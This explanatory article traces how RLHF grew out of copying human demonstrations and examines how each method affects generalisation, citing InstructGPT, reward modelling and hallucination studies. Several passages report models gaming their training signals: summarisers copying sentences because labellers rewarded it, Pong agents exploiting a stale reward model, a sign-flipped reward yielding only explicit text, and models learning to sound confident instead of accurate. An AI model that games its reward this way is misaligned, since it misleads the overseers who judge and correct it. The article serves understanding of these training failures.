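# From human-written answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback: what changed in how language models generalise

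## How people moved from writing answers to judging them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that a language model has written, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. In an older method, people write good answers for the model to copy. AI developers use both to turn a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks. Researchers, chiefly at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked out the feedback method between 2017 and 2022 and added it on top of copying. A common claim is that this improved generalisation, meaning that a model trained on feedback copes better with unfamiliar questions than one that has only copied.

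### What a base model does with a question

Both methods usually start from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. When given a question, it produces whatever would plausibly come next on a page where that question appeared, which is often not an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories. This is a plausible continuation, since web pages that list writing prompts are common. Asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options and nothing else. The researchers chose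 these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not select among the outputs. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

GPT-3 could follow instructions, since it gave a real answer to the code question about half the time and generally did better when a few worked examples came before the request. Its failures came from its training objective, which was to predict text such as web pages. That task overlaps with carrying out an instruction but is not the same. As OpenAI cofounder John Schulman put it on the podcast TalkRL, base models are "just trying to imitate the training corpus".

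OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes training on human-written answers and human judgements as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, because this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. So when a model trained this way handles a new topic well, it had most of the knowledge involved before anyone wrote or judged an answer. The written answers and judgements mainly affect which of its abilities the model uses, and when.

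### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy answers written by people. A person writes a demonstration of how the model should answer a prompt, and training makes each token of that answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training doesn't use the model's own answers. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues built, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

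In a comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. They don't need to be able to write a good answer, only to understand enough to tell a good one from a bad one. In practice, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons from a single careful reading of the prompt.

Even so, people cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so a reward model scores the answers instead. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training on the comparisons raises the number for answers people preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then used to score answers no one had seen. The reward model therefore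 has to generalise too, and the quality of the rest of the training depends on how well it does.

The last step is RLHF proper. The model in training, which researchers call the policy because it assigns probabilities to answers, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. This is called on-policy learning because the model learns from answers it has just produced itself. It needs prompts but no new human work. OpenAI used 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts for this step. Training normally includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into high-scoring text that makes no sense.

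### What counts as generalising

A model generalises when it does well on things its training data did not contain. The topic may be new, as when a model that learned to summarise Reddit posts is given a news article. The task may be new, as when a model that has mostly practised writing and brainstorming has to explain code. The language may be new; over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so the French frog story counts as a test. The judges may also be new, and people outside the group of contractors may not like the answers as much as the contractors did. Success with one kind of new material is weak evidence of success with the others. Researchers call test material in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or is of a different kind.

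Researchers also measure the result in three ways. The simplest is absolute performance on out-of-distribution inputs, or how good the answers are. The second is the generalisation gap, which is in-distribution performance minus out-of-distribution performance and shows how much worse a model does when conditions change. Third, where people have judged two models head to head, researchers can compare the win rate, the share of judgements that favour one model's answer, on familiar and new inputs.

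A model's score on new questions and the gap between its scores on familiar and new questions can rank models differently. Suppose model A scores 60 on familiar questions and 45 on new ones, while model B scores 40 and 30. These are invented figures. A does better on new questions by 15 points, but its gap is also larger, at 15 points against 10, so B would seem to generalise better if judged by the gap alone. Both models keep three quarters of their familiar-question score. A's gap is larger only because it had more points to lose, and a model that scored 10 on both kinds of question would have no gap at all.

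Win rates have a different problem, which is that they only measure how one model compares with another. Suppose judges prefer model A's answers to model B's 70% of the time on familiar questions and 60% on new ones. The same drop could occur if both models did worse on the new questions or if B did better.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new judges by training them on the choices of some contractors and testing them on the choices of others. The models predicted 72.4% of choices correctly for contractors whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% for those whose judgements were not, where guessing would get 50%. The 2.8-point gap is small, but it concerns only new judges, and the result may not hold for a policy trained against the reward model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues,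 2023) accordingly examines SFT, reward modelling and RLHF one stage at a time.

### Judging video clips, 2017 and 2018

The history is easiest to follow through changes in what researchers paid people to do. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid people to watch very short videos. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they wanted to train software agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They illustrated the difficulty with the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Imitation did not help when the agent's body was very different from a human's.

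Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing an Atari video game or moving a simulated robot. They said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while the agent trained against it, and they kept sending out new clips of the agent's current behaviour for comparison. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people were much more consistent when comparing.

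The method drew attention because it needed so little human feedback. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

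The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which gave the agent something to learn from early on. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run.

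One of the side experiments matters more for generalisation than the headline results. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, performance dropped. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only from the agent's early behaviour, and then had to score behaviour that had changed. The remedy was to keep asking people to compare examples of what the agent was currently doing. Later work on language models had to deal with the same out-of-distribution problem.

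A year later, some of the same researchers returned to copying. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined expert demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. The combination beat pure imitation on seven games and reached strictly superhuman play on two, without access to the game's score. This is an early case of a model trained with feedback outperforming the people it had copied. It doesn't show how models handle new inputs, because the agents played the games they had trained on.

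### Judging text, 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by later standards. Workers from the labelling company Scale AI read four pieces of text at a time and picked the best.

Training a model this way to change its style took few judgements. The researchers wanted continuations of book excerpts that were either cheerful or vividly descriptive, and 5,000 judgements were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. More judgements brought no clear gain.

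Training models to summarise took 60,000 judgements, but the models mostly learned to copy, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Of the sentences in their summaries, 71% came whole from the source for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The models copied with some skill, skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred their summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but the models lost to a trivial program that returned the first three sentences of the text.

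The instructions partly explain why labellers preferred copied summaries. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news, while a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. But the human-written summaries were accurate too, and labellers still voted against them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the other reason: labellers wanted to work fast, and picking whichever summary copied was fast. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the message better. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where chance agreement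 would be 25%.

The model generalised well, but it had learned a shortcut. On articles it had not trained on, it did just what the labellers rewarded, so a win rate from the same labellers could not have revealed the shortcut.

The same project produced a cruder example when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward and, with it, the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent English but was now optimised to produce the lowest-rated content. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

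Collecting labels during training made quality control difficult. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes to keep up with the training run, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless worker's choices by the time anyone noticed. The researchers proposed collecting judgements in large batches in future. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected most of its comparisons on outputs from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models and kept in close touch with its contractors, who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

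### Writing again, then approving, then ranking

OpenAI trained the first instruction-following models it offered to customers on human-written demonstrations alone, without comparisons between answers. An early version went live in January 2021. At first, contractors had to write the prompts too, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access. Once the early models were available, customers typed instructions into them, and those instructions made up most of the prompts used to train the next models.

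An intermediate kind of model came next, though accounts of this history often leave it out. In an index of its models for researchers, OpenAI later explained that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which customers used through much of 2022, came from supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Most of those samples came from models that had already been fine-tuned, and few if any came from base models. Neither text-davinci model was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it presented the method as RLHF and mentioned in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". Many users missed this and spent months attributing the quirks of text-davinci-002 to RLHF.

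The mix-up matters because people often use one name for two changes. The first is that the model, rather than people, produces the answers. The second is that the model trains against a score instead of copying approved answers. The intermediate models partly made the first change but not the second, so if they generalised better than models trained on demonstrations alone, reinforcement learning could not be the reason.

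The research version of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, made both changes. Contractors wrote demonstrations and also ranked answers written by the models. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, then trained the policy against it. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI released a model of this type to customers, text-davinci-003, in late November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT.

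ChatGPT was trained by the same method, with conversations in place of single instructions, so people still wrote answers before they judged them. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers first wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Later they talked with the chatbot, and OpenAI took messages at random from those conversations, had the model produce alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

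By 2025 developers had passed some of the judging to machines. In many training runs a language model grades the answers, often against written principles or a marking scheme. Where a task has a definite right result, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can use a verifiable reward. This reward comes from a check, such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests.

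## Copying human-written answers, and why it can fail on new inputs

SFT uses the same next-token prediction that produces a base model, on a much smaller body of text. Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Only the tokens of the answer count.

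Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, a contractor has written "It is Paris", and each word is one token. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "It", 0.8 to "is" and 0.9 to "Paris", the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to raise all three probabilities. Once they reach 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss is 0.18 and the model gives this exact answer 84% of the time.

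About two thirds of the initial loss comes from "It", a word that has nothing to do with geography. The loss still penalises a model that assigns a higher probability to "Paris" as the first word.

### What copying achieves

Models trained to copy answers generalise to tasks they weren't trained on. In 2021 two projects, FLAN and T0, added instructions to examples from existing language datasets, which cover tasks such as classification, question answering and translation. They trained models to reproduce the reference answers, and the models improved on tasks left out of training. Ouyang and colleagues, who review this line of work, call the improvement a consistent finding, whether or not the prompt includes worked examples.

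In 2023, LIMA's developers fine-tuned a base model on only about 1,000 high-quality examples and obtained a competitive assistant, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The developers took this as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training and that fine-tuning teaches it a style or format for dealing with users. Copying human-written answers also takes little computing power. The SFT stage of the largest InstructGPT model used about 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, and the RLHF stage used 12 times as much as the SFT stage.

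How well copied behaviour generalises depends heavily on what the demonstrations cover. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, then tested both on its customers' requests. They did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, worse than the SFT model that had copied 13,000 demonstrations, and much worse than InstructGPT. More of the same data would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's score from the reward model stopped rising after 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

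This comparison puts FLAN and T0 at a disadvantage, because customers' requests were out-of-distribution for them, whereas the SFT model had trained on requests from different customers of the same service. Still, it shows that a model trained on a very large number of demonstrations of one kind of task can be mediocre at another. Researchers have given several more specific reasons why copying might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

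### Small slips in long answers

During training, the model predicts each token from text written by a person, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model produces a bad word early on, the rest of the answer continues from an opening that no demonstrator would have written.

Researchers have studied this failure on new inputs most closely in machines that copy physical behaviour, such as simulated cars. A car that has learned from a human driver drifts slightly off line, encounters a view of the road that was not in its training data, steers a little worse and drifts further. Suppose the learner makes an error on a fraction ε of steps in situations that the demonstrator visited, and a run lasts T steps. In the worst case, the total number of errors grows in proportion to εT². The usual remedy is to let the learner act, ask an expert what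 it should have done in the situations it reached, and train it on those corrections. The worst-case total then grows only in proportion to εT.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The two bounds are 100 errors and 1 error. The bound of 100 is uninformative for 100 steps, and it is looser than necessary, because even if one slip ruined every step after it, the expected number of bad steps would be about 37. That number would fall to 1 if the learner recovered from each slip at once, so the damage depends mostly on how well the learner recovers. Unfamiliar inputs also make slips more common. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 95%.

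Language models probably do not drift the way cars do. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, so an unusual word need not be a mistake. A base model has also been trained on plenty of text in which people make errors and then correct them. Models rarely go off course completely. When they get stuck, they tend to repeat a phrase, and each repetition makes the next more likely, but researchers have not agreed on the cause.

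There is better support for a milder version of the problem. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, John Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake as one cause of hallucination, in which a model states things it has made up. Models that have given a wrong answer and then a false justification for it can often recognise the justification as false when they see it separately. This suggests that they produced it to fit the answer they had already given, rather than out of ignorance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also names the switch from human text to the model's own text as one reason SFT falls short, but does not estimate how much of the shortfall the switch explains.

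### A synonym can cost as much as a false fact

Stiennon and colleagues also object that the loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a demonstration reads "The trial began in March". The model gives "began" a probability of 0.3 because it favours "started", and gives "March" a probability of 0.3 because it favours "May". Each word adds 1.20 to the loss, even though "started" would preserve the meaning and "May" would get the month wrong.

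In principle, enough data would solve this. Some writers use "started", so a model that has seen many demonstrations gives that word some probability. Careful writers don't give the wrong month, so a model that copied them perfectly would use either verb and get the month right. In a note on why language models might need reinforcement learning, Goldberg (2023) considers the related objection that SFT punishes a model for valid answers in different words, but finds it unconvincing because supervised learning works very well in practice.

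But no model is a perfect copy, and the InstructGPT project shows that the loss can be a poor guide to quality. The SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the training data. Human ratings and reward model scores kept improving with further passes, and OpenAI trained for 16. A likely explanation is that repeated training made the models very confident about particular wordings. The loss penalises that confidence heavily when another writer has worded an answer differently, but people reading the models' answers don't mind it.

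OpenAI therefore chose its final SFT models by their reward-model scores, which had predicted human preferences better than the loss had. This means that human judgements helped select the SFT models in its published comparisons, and those models were not products of copying alone.

### Copying the writers' weaknesses

A model that minimises the loss has to put some probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which varied in quality. One user asking for advice about a first date said they were "a bit scared" in the post but "terrified" in the summary.

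Their results fit the idea that copying brings a model to roughly the level of the people it copies. Labellers marked summaries from 1 to 7 and gave full marks to 23% of the users' own summaries, 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to copy such summaries, and 45% of those from a model of the same size trained on feedback.

A model can still do better than the writers it copies. If nine writers in ten get a fact right and the model learns these proportions exactly, it will be wrong a tenth of the time when it samples its answers, but never when it always gives the most probable one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models wrote better summaries when they picked the most probable token at each step. This removes writers' occasional mistakes but not faults that most of them share, and always choosing probable text can lead to repetition.

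Developers can also improve the demonstrations. LIMA's developers selected theirs carefully, and OpenAI trained its text-davinci models on top-rated model answers as well as human ones. Hiring better-informed writers, however, makes a different problem worse.

### When the writer knows more than the model

Leo Gao described this problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) (behaviour cloning is another name for copying demonstrations). A person who writes an answer often relies on a piece of information, h, that the model does not have. To predict the answer x, the model can only average over the values that h might take:

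P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as if the guess had been observed. Suppose contractors look up the populations of small towns and state them without hedging. A model that has copied them perfectly, when asked about a town that barely appears in its training data, will state a plausible number just as firmly, because the contractors never hedged. Better training would not prevent these confident guesses, since they result from copying the contractors accurately.

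The mismatch also occurs when the model knows more than the writer, in which case it copies questions and caution it doesn't need. It can arise even when the model and writer have the same information. If a model is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies, it will use a calculator too rarely. In theory, developers could put everything the writer knows into the prompt, but people leave too much unstated for this to be practical. Gao thought the worst part was that nothing signals the failure, because a written guess looks the same as knowledge.

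Schulman's talk made the argument well known. In one example, reported by The Decoder, a demonstration asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". If the base model's training data covered the film, this teaches the model to use what it has learned; otherwise, it teaches the model to answer without the information it needs. The contractor who writes the demonstration cannot tell which is happening. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, as many open models were on ChatGPT's in 2023. Goldberg adds that the small model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

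Goldberg's version of the argument applies to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and much less to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When a demonstration contains a fact that the model lacks, training may just make it memorise that question and answer, which does little harm. The harm comes if the model generalises from the example, as developers usually want, because it then learns to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the facts. Goldberg concludes that copying alone cannot teach truthfulness and that some form of reinforcement learning is required, because it would give most made-up answers a low score.

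The reasoning correctly describes a model that copies its demonstrations perfectly. The effect on a real model depends on how many of the facts in its demonstrations are new to it and on whether it memorises them or generalises, which only experiments can determine. The conclusion about reinforcement learning also assumes that developers cannot find out what a model knows before they train it.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

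A scoring rule can favour admitting uncertainty over guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability p of being right expects to score p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, by answering. That is a gain of 0.6 points at 90% confidence and a loss of 0.6 at 60%, so answering is better than "I don't know" only above 75%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 for a 90% threshold.

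Goldberg suggested a reward of this sort. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations of language models and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The rest give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model scores better on average by guessing, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. In a talk on the paper, Kalai recommended giving 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for wrong answers that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers.

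Kalai attributes less of the problem to copying. In this view, base models are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often things are true, but they still cannot always tell fact from fiction. Later training and testing score "I don't know" as low as a wrong answer. This is compatible with the mismatch argument, since demonstrations could teach a model to bluff in a way that this scoring then reinforces. But if Kalai is right, switching from copying to reinforcement learning is not enough, because reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring would teach a model to guess every time.

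Even a good scoring rule can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Schulman and Goldberg both proposed teaching the model to express uncertainty by copying human-written answers, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. This requires the model to have some internal signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Schulman thought that models have one, at least for simple questions. Goldberg warned that models might learn to decline to answer too often, and that the rewards would be hard to set.

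RLHF as OpenAI practised it did not use such a rule. Rankings do not record how much better one answer is than another, so there was no fixed penalty for a falsehood. Labellers also often lacked the information to check a claim, and according to Schulman they were approving "what's convincing, what sounds right". Gao noted that the KL penalty was a further obstacle, because it penalises a model for becoming more honest about its uncertainty at the same rate as for any other change.

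### Teaching a model facts it did not know

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether learning new facts makes a model more likely to make things up. To find out what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, they asked it many factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is, and collected 170 answers to each under varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

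The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and including them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and the unknown facts had clearly harmed its performance. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions that the base model had always got right was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. When it was trained only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on the same questions hardly changed.

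As the mismatch argument predicts, the harm also appeared on kinds of question absent from the training data, though it was smaller. In a straight-line fit by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 0.3 on new kinds for every tenth of the training data that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model slightly worse at naming founders.

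Gekhman and colleagues think that the model had picked up a habit of giving answers not grounded in its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that suggests another mechanism. They found that newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. On that account, the errors come from particular new names and places appearing where they don't belong, rather than from a general habit. The same paper also describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues that better supports the habit explanation. When given questions they could not answer, their fine-tuned models gave the kind of response that the fine-tuning data had paired with unknown questions. Both mechanisms may operate at once, and we cannot tell them apart from falling accuracy alone.

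If models imitate the way their training data handled unknown facts, changing the data should help. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Relabelling also stopped longer training from reducing the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

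Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, the original model averages −0.14 per question and the relabelled one +0.14. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the averages are −1.28 and −0.31, and a model that declined every question would beat both. The relabelled model did learn to decline questions by copying alone, without reinforcement learning, which weakens Goldberg's claim that copying cannot teach this. But relabelling requires testing the model's knowledge first, which took more than 15 million answers for this one dataset.

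The experiment also complicates the idea behind LIMA. Training on facts the model knew perfectly gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6%. Most of the improvement came on test questions that the model also got right only some of the time before training. If fine-tuning taught only style and format, the choice of facts should not have mattered, but the model was learning how to use knowledge it held less securely.

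All these results come from one model that gave short factual answers, and the worst harm appeared only after far more training than was useful. Research on longer answers points the same way, though. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* (2024) that fine-tuning on more factual responses did not necessarily make a model more factual. In the key comparison, as Gekhman and colleagues describe it, one model learned from text that a base model had written unaided, and another learned from text written with the help of retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, presumably because the documents contained facts that were new to it. Meta's developers applied this lesson to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model already knew.

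### InstructGPT's own figures

If copying teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning discourages it, InstructGPT should have made things up less than the SFT model it started from. OpenAI published two relevant measurements, which combine results from models of different sizes.

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added information that was not in the supplied text (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
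| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

RLHF worsened the result on the first measurement. Ouyang and colleagues give a higher figure for InstructGPT, 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. With either figure, InstructGPT invented things more than twice as often as the SFT model. Accounts that compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3 correctly report that invention halved, but they omit the larger reduction that copying had already achieved.

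This result weakens the claim that RLHF cures hallucination, but it does not directly test the mismatch argument. The measurement covers tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the answer needs. A contractor summarising a supplied text relies on little knowledge that the model lacks, so there is less reason to expect that copying the contractor's answers would teach the model to make things up.

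TruthfulQA is a more suitable test because models must answer its 817 questions from their own knowledge. The SFT model did slightly worse than GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored twice as high as the SFT model. Schulman and Goldberg would predict this pattern. But the questions are about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can fail them by repeating a myth it has read many times, which is a different fault from inventing a fact. The improvement was also uneven, since the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

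Several things could explain why RLHF increased invention in the summarising tasks. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The reward may therefore have favoured fuller answers over strictly faithful ones. Longer answers also leave more room for invention. In a separate test of offensive language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model sometimes wrote very short or degenerate responses, which could have made it look safer than it was. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that reward models learn the human preference for confident, fluent answers, so a model can raise its score by sounding sure. Lin and colleagues also trace part of the loss of factual accuracy in their own models to the reinforcement learning stage.

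OpenAI had instructed its labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT learned to hedge, but not always where it should. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave theories from "some experts" as if the premise were true, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

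## Learning a reward model from comparisons

Someone who has never summarised a court judgment can still read two summaries beside the original and notice that one leaves out the verdict. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful where a good demonstration takes rare skill or a lot of time. Kirk and colleagues point out that comparing can also be faster than writing. Some researchers also argue that judging is easier for a model to learn.

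Comparisons can still be expensive. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, part of an effort that took labellers thousands of hours. The expense kept them from collecting an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they compared RLHF with imitating Reddit users' own summaries and did not test it against imitating demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons.

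People also disagree about which answer is better. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another about as often, at 73%. A reward model trained on choices like these cannot predict all of them.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

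P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable, by reducing the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. It predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the person didn't choose. It pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27 after a choice of A, and together with a strength of 0.73 after a choice of B.

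Over many similar pairs, these pushes cancel out when the gap matches the share of people who prefer each answer. If 73% of people prefer A, the average loss is 0.58 with a gap of 1, 0.66 with a gap of 2 and 0.69 with no gap. A well-trained reward model therefore gives two answers nearly equal scores when people are evenly split between them, and very different scores when almost everyone prefers the same one.

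Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. When a labeller prefers one bad answer to another, the comparison doesn't record that both are bad. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, which gave the scores a reference point but added no information about quality. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't directly determine whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

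The rule makes a stronger assumption, that one scale fits everybody. If half of all readers want a short answer and half want a detailed one, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, the best fit gives both answers the same score. The reward model then treats a real difference between people as random noise.

### Why one prompt's pairs stay together

A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Those 36 pairs carry much less information than 36 separate judgements, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28.

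Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, this overlap made the reward model overfit after a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training comparisons that did not help with new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model on the same answer eight times.

The researchers instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaged their losses. The model stopped overfitting and predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each answer once instead of once for every pair that included it. Averaging kept a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

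InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models needed more computing power, and their training could be unstable.

### New topics and new labellers

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters matched the labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, and one with 1.3 billion matched it 62.4% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

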